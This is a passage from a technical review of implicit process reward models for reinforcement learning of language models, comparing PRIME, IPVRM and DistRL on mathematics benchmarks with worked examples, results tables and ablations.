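4. Update the scorer on the same solutions with the cross-entropy loss.
5. Combine the token scores with the outcomes and update the policy.

The scorer is implicit in form, but it is a separate network from the policy. PRIME therefore trains two networks and keeps a third for reference, so it gives up much of DPO's saving. The advantage of token t is

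A_t = Σ γ^(s−t) · [score of token s − b] + outcome − average outcome of the other solutions,

where the sum runs from token t to the end, γ discounts later tokens, and b is the other solutions' average token score. Suppose two of four solutions are correct. For a correct one, the outcome part is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. If its last three tokens score 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, b is 0.1 and γ is 1, their advantages are 0.77, 0.57 and 0.77. The weak middle token gets less credit, though still a positive amount.

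Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 240 steps with several reinforcement learning algorithms and measured its average accuracy on seven math and coding benchmarks. RLOO compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the other solutions, while basic REINFORCE uses the reward directly.

| Algorithm | Outcome reward only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9% | 41.0% |
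| PPO | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| GRPO | 36.1% | 37.8% |
| REINFORCE | 36.0% | 37.8% |

With RLOO, PRIME lengthened a training step by 28 per cent, from 531 seconds to 680. But it needed only 40 per cent as many steps to match the training reward of the outcome-only version, so it took about half the time overall. In a separate test with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, PRIME reached 18.8 per cent accuracy in 1.2 hours, while VinePPO, which estimates values by sampling completions, took 13.9 hours to reach 18.4 per cent.

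The scorer had to be updated during training. A scorer trained in advance on 500,000 extra solutions started out accurate but got worse as the policy changed, while updated scorers improved. Starting the scorer from the policy's initial model worked better than starting from the pre-trained scorer. The researchers suggest that this reduced distribution shift. Making the scorer larger than the policy did not help. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, scorers of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters led to average accuracies of 32.0, 32.6 and 31.8 per cent.

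Another of their experiments raises doubts about how much of the gain comes from token-level credit. Using the implicit model as a reward gave 37.8 per cent, 1.8 points above plain REINFORCE. Using it as a value function, which subtracts the score of the text so far from the outcome, gave 36.6 per cent. With γ = 1, as in this test, the advantages in the two versions differ only by the implicit score of the complete solution, which is the same for every token. Adding this response-level score therefore accounts for 1.2 of the 1.8 points. These are single runs with small differences, but they suggest that a second score for the whole solution may matter more than dividing the credit among tokens.

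The extra term also weakens Cui and colleagues' argument that PRIME is a form of potential-based shaping and so preserves the best policy. That guarantee requires a final potential of zero, but here the final potential is the score of the complete solution. The best policy stays the same if that score agrees with the checker but can change if the score is wrong.

### The mismatch between totals and parts

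Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, object that these methods train one quantity and use another. The loss compares the total log-ratio of a finished solution with its outcome, but reinforcement learning and error-finding use the log-ratios of single tokens or steps, which the loss does not evaluate individually.

They then argue that training leaves the parts largely undetermined. This is true in practice, as it is for DPO's token scores, because the data cover only a few solutions per problem. How credit is divided among the parts therefore depends on how the network generalises.

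The network may therefore assign credit to anything that tends to accompany success. In Gao and colleagues' training data, solution steps have tags such as "ASSESS" and "VERIFY". If correct solutions contain "VERIFY" more often, a model could fit the outcomes by rewarding the tag instead of the calculation that produced the right answer. This is plausible because studies have found that implicit rewards rely on surface wording. Such a model could still rank solutions that have the tags but would fail on text without them.

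The evidence comes mainly from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and flawless solutions, so a model that locates 30 per cent of the errors and recognises 60 per cent of the flawless solutions scores 40. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu et al., 2025) reports 31.3 for EurusPRM, which was trained with the implicit objective. The paper's own model scored 53.0 after learning from step labels copied from the final outcome, with a correction for the resulting noise. The two models differ in more than their objective, so the mismatch may not explain the whole gap.

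Gao and colleagues trained several scorers on solutions from the same model. Implicit models ranked new solutions in the training format about as well as the other scorers, but often did much worse on ProcessBench, whose solutions have a different format. This fits the objection, but ProcessBench also changes the task from ranking solutions to locating errors. A test with labelled steps in the training format would show whether the format causes the worse results.

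### Training every prefix to predict success

Gao and colleagues' remedy, the *implicit prefix-value reward model* (IPVRM), keeps the log-ratio but trains it at every token. A *prefix* is the problem plus the solution up to some point. Let V be β times the sum of the log-ratios in a prefix with t solution tokens, and let v = V/t. The loss for that prefix is

−log σ(v − m) if the finished solution is correct, and −log [1 − σ(v + m)] if it is wrong,

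averaged over all the prefixes of the solution. The margin m pushes the scores of successful and unsuccessful solutions apart. The researchers used β = 10 and m = 5. If the log-ratios of a 20-token prefix add up to 12, V is 120 and v is 6. The loss is 0.31 if the solution ends correctly and 11 if it doesn't.

Every prefix of a correct solution gets the label 1, even one that ends in a mistake the model later corrects, because the label records how one continuation turned out, not whether the steps so far are right. Suppose a solution has an 80 per cent chance of success, and a wrong step cuts this to 30 per cent. Three in ten continuations will still succeed, giving the prefix the label 1, but over many samples the best prediction is 0.3, so the step's estimated effect is correctly negative. Like any value, the target depends on the policy that finishes the solution. σ(v) itself is not a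 calibrated probability, because of the margin and the balanced training data.

The score of a token or step is still the same log-ratio, which is the change in V that it causes. Only the training has changed. The loss uses v while the step scores use V, so some mismatch remains. In the example, a next token with a log-ratio of 0.3 raises V from 120 to 123 but lowers v from 6 to 5.86, so it gets a positive score even though the predicted chance of success has fallen. During reinforcement learning, the researchers subtract the group's average from the scores of sampled tokens, which may offset part of this effect.

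### Results for four models

The table compares IPVRM with a DPO reward, with the ordinary implicit process reward model, and with Q-RM, the explicit model that scores tokens. Best-of-n accuracy is the average over two mathematics benchmarks and three values of n (4, 16 and 64 solutions).

| Starting model | Test | DPO | Implicit process | IPVRM | Q-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | ProcessBench F1 | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
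| | Best-of-n | 26.3% | 25.1% | 28.1% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | ProcessBench F1 | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
| | Best-of-n | 46.7% | 46.7% | 46.8% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | ProcessBench F1 | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| | Best-of-n | 7.7% | 8.4% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | ProcessBench F1 | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| | Best-of-n | 19.9% | 20.3% | 20.7% | 19.7% |

IPVRM found errors better than both other implicit models in every case, though by only about 3 points on the largest model. Its lead over Q-RM, an explicit model, was below 1 point except on Llama-3.2-1B. So training on prefixes brings implicit scores up to the level of a good explicit model, with little sign that it makes them better than that.

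These F1 scores use only the step's own tokens. Yuan and colleagues' method scores the whole prefix up to the end of the step. With that method, IPVRM's F1 on Qwen3-0.6B was 32.1, compared with 23.8 for the ordinary implicit model. IPVRM learns to score prefixes, but it locates errors better from the differences between those scores. That makes sense, because a prefix can still look promising just after a mistake if everything before it was good.

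Gao and colleagues then trained policies. The table shows the policies' average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with eight sampled answers per problem. The last column shows results with an added extension called distribution-level reinforcement learning (DistRL).

| Starting model | GRPO, outcome only | PRIME | GRPO with DPO reward | GRPO with IPVRM | DistRL with IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
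| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 16.3% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 34.4% | 34.3% | 36.3% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.2% | 3.9% | 4.5% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.8% | 9.2% | 8.8% | 9.9% | 10.3% |

Adding step scores to the outcome reward can worsen results, as it did with the DPO reward on two of the four models. PRIME's advantage over outcome-only training was much smaller here than in Cui and colleagues' tests, and it disappeared on the Llama models. IPVRM beat outcome-only GRPO by 1.8 and 2.8 points on the Qwen models, but by only 0.5 and 0.1 on the Llama models. The table doesn't report variation between runs, so the Llama differences could easily be due to chance.

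### Updates to tokens the policy did not choose

Ordinary reinforcement learning updates the policy only on the tokens it sampled. But a single run of an implicit model gives a log-ratio for every token in the vocabulary, so it can also score the alternatives. DistRL uses these scores to update the policy on every token to which it gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. On Qwen3-0.6B, an average of 1.33 tokens per position met this threshold, so most positions had no second candidate. The extra updates barely increased memory use and did not lengthen the training steps.

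Gao and colleagues expected unreliable scores to do more damage when applied to more tokens, but their results do not support this. DistRL raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy by 1.4 points with the ordinary implicit process reward, from 13.3 to 14.7 per cent, and by 0.4 points with IPVRM.

The scores of single tokens were also poor predictors of the final result. Gao and colleagues took 2,500 candidate tokens from partly written solutions and sampled one completion from each. The correlation between a token's score and the success of its completion was 0.02. Some of that weakness is unavoidable, since one token rarely determines whether a long solution succeeds and a single completion is a noisy measure. The cumulative score was a better predictor, distinguishing successes from failures 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They therefore describe the token scores as a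 local nudge towards text that the reward model scores highly, and keep the checked outcome as the main signal.

### Which parts of IPVRM matter

The best weighting of prefixes depends on how the scorer is used. On Qwen3-0.6B, giving later prefixes more weight raised best-of-n accuracy on MATH from 45.2 to 46.5 per cent but lowered the ProcessBench score from 39.1 to 37.2. Giving earlier prefixes more weight lowered MATH accuracy to 43.1 per cent and raised the ProcessBench score to 40.1. Removing the margin lowered the ProcessBench score only to 37.0, so the margin does not account for most of the improvement over the ordinary implicit model. IPVRM also divides by length and uses a different β, and none of the ablations separates the effects of these changes from that of the prefix labels.

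Updating the scorer during reinforcement learning is difficult when the policy solves most attempts at a problem, because nearly all the new labels are positive. On Llama-3.2-1B, plain updates made the scorer's accuracy collapse towards chance, and the resulting policy was worse than one trained with a frozen scorer. The solution was to give rarer outcomes more weight and adjust the threshold for the problem's difficulty. If 75 per cent of the solutions are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 0.25 and each wrong one 0.75, so the two groups have equal total weight.

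This balancing accounts for much of IPVRM's success in policy training. With DistRL on Qwen3-0.6B, replacing the ordinary implicit model with IPVRM raised accuracy from 14.7 to 15.4 per cent, and balancing the updates raised it to 16.7. The run with the ordinary implicit model did not use balancing, so the mismatch may explain only part of its lower accuracy.

### From checked answers to human preferences

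A log-ratio can be split into token scores whether or not a task has a correct answer. DPO models trained on human preferences also provide token scores, and *AgentRM* (2025) applies the idea to agents with graded results by fitting the log-ratio to the agent's measured progress on a task. Labels are harder to get for tasks without a correct answer. PRIME and IPVRM need a new label for every solution the policy samples, and human judges can't provide these immediately as a program can.

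Preference labels also differ from correctness labels because whether people chose a response depends on the response they compared it with. Labelling every prefix of a chosen response 1 would therefore make the scores depend partly on the quality of the other response. A pointwise rating would avoid this, but another reward model would have to rate new responses, and its errors would carry over into the prefix scores. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended tasks would require a frozen reward model or costly human feedback, and they tested neither.

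Checked outcomes also limit the damage from bad step scores. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that step scores often help in choosing among solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear because policies can exploit noise in the scores. Adding up the scores makes this worse because one falsely high score can outweigh a serious mistake. PURE, a method described in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), uses the lowest score instead. If three steps score 0.3, −0.5 and 0.9, the sum is 0.7, but PURE gives the first two steps −0.5 each and the last step 0. PRIME and IPVRM both add up the scores and rely on the checker to correct the result, but there would be no such check with human preferences.

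No experiment has yet compared prefix training with ordinary DPO scores on human-labelled passages of open-ended text. Gao and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, and Cui and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion. IPVRM's lead on ProcessBench and its best-of-n gain were both much smaller at 8 billion parameters than at 0.6 billion, so its value for larger models is uncertain even in mathematics.
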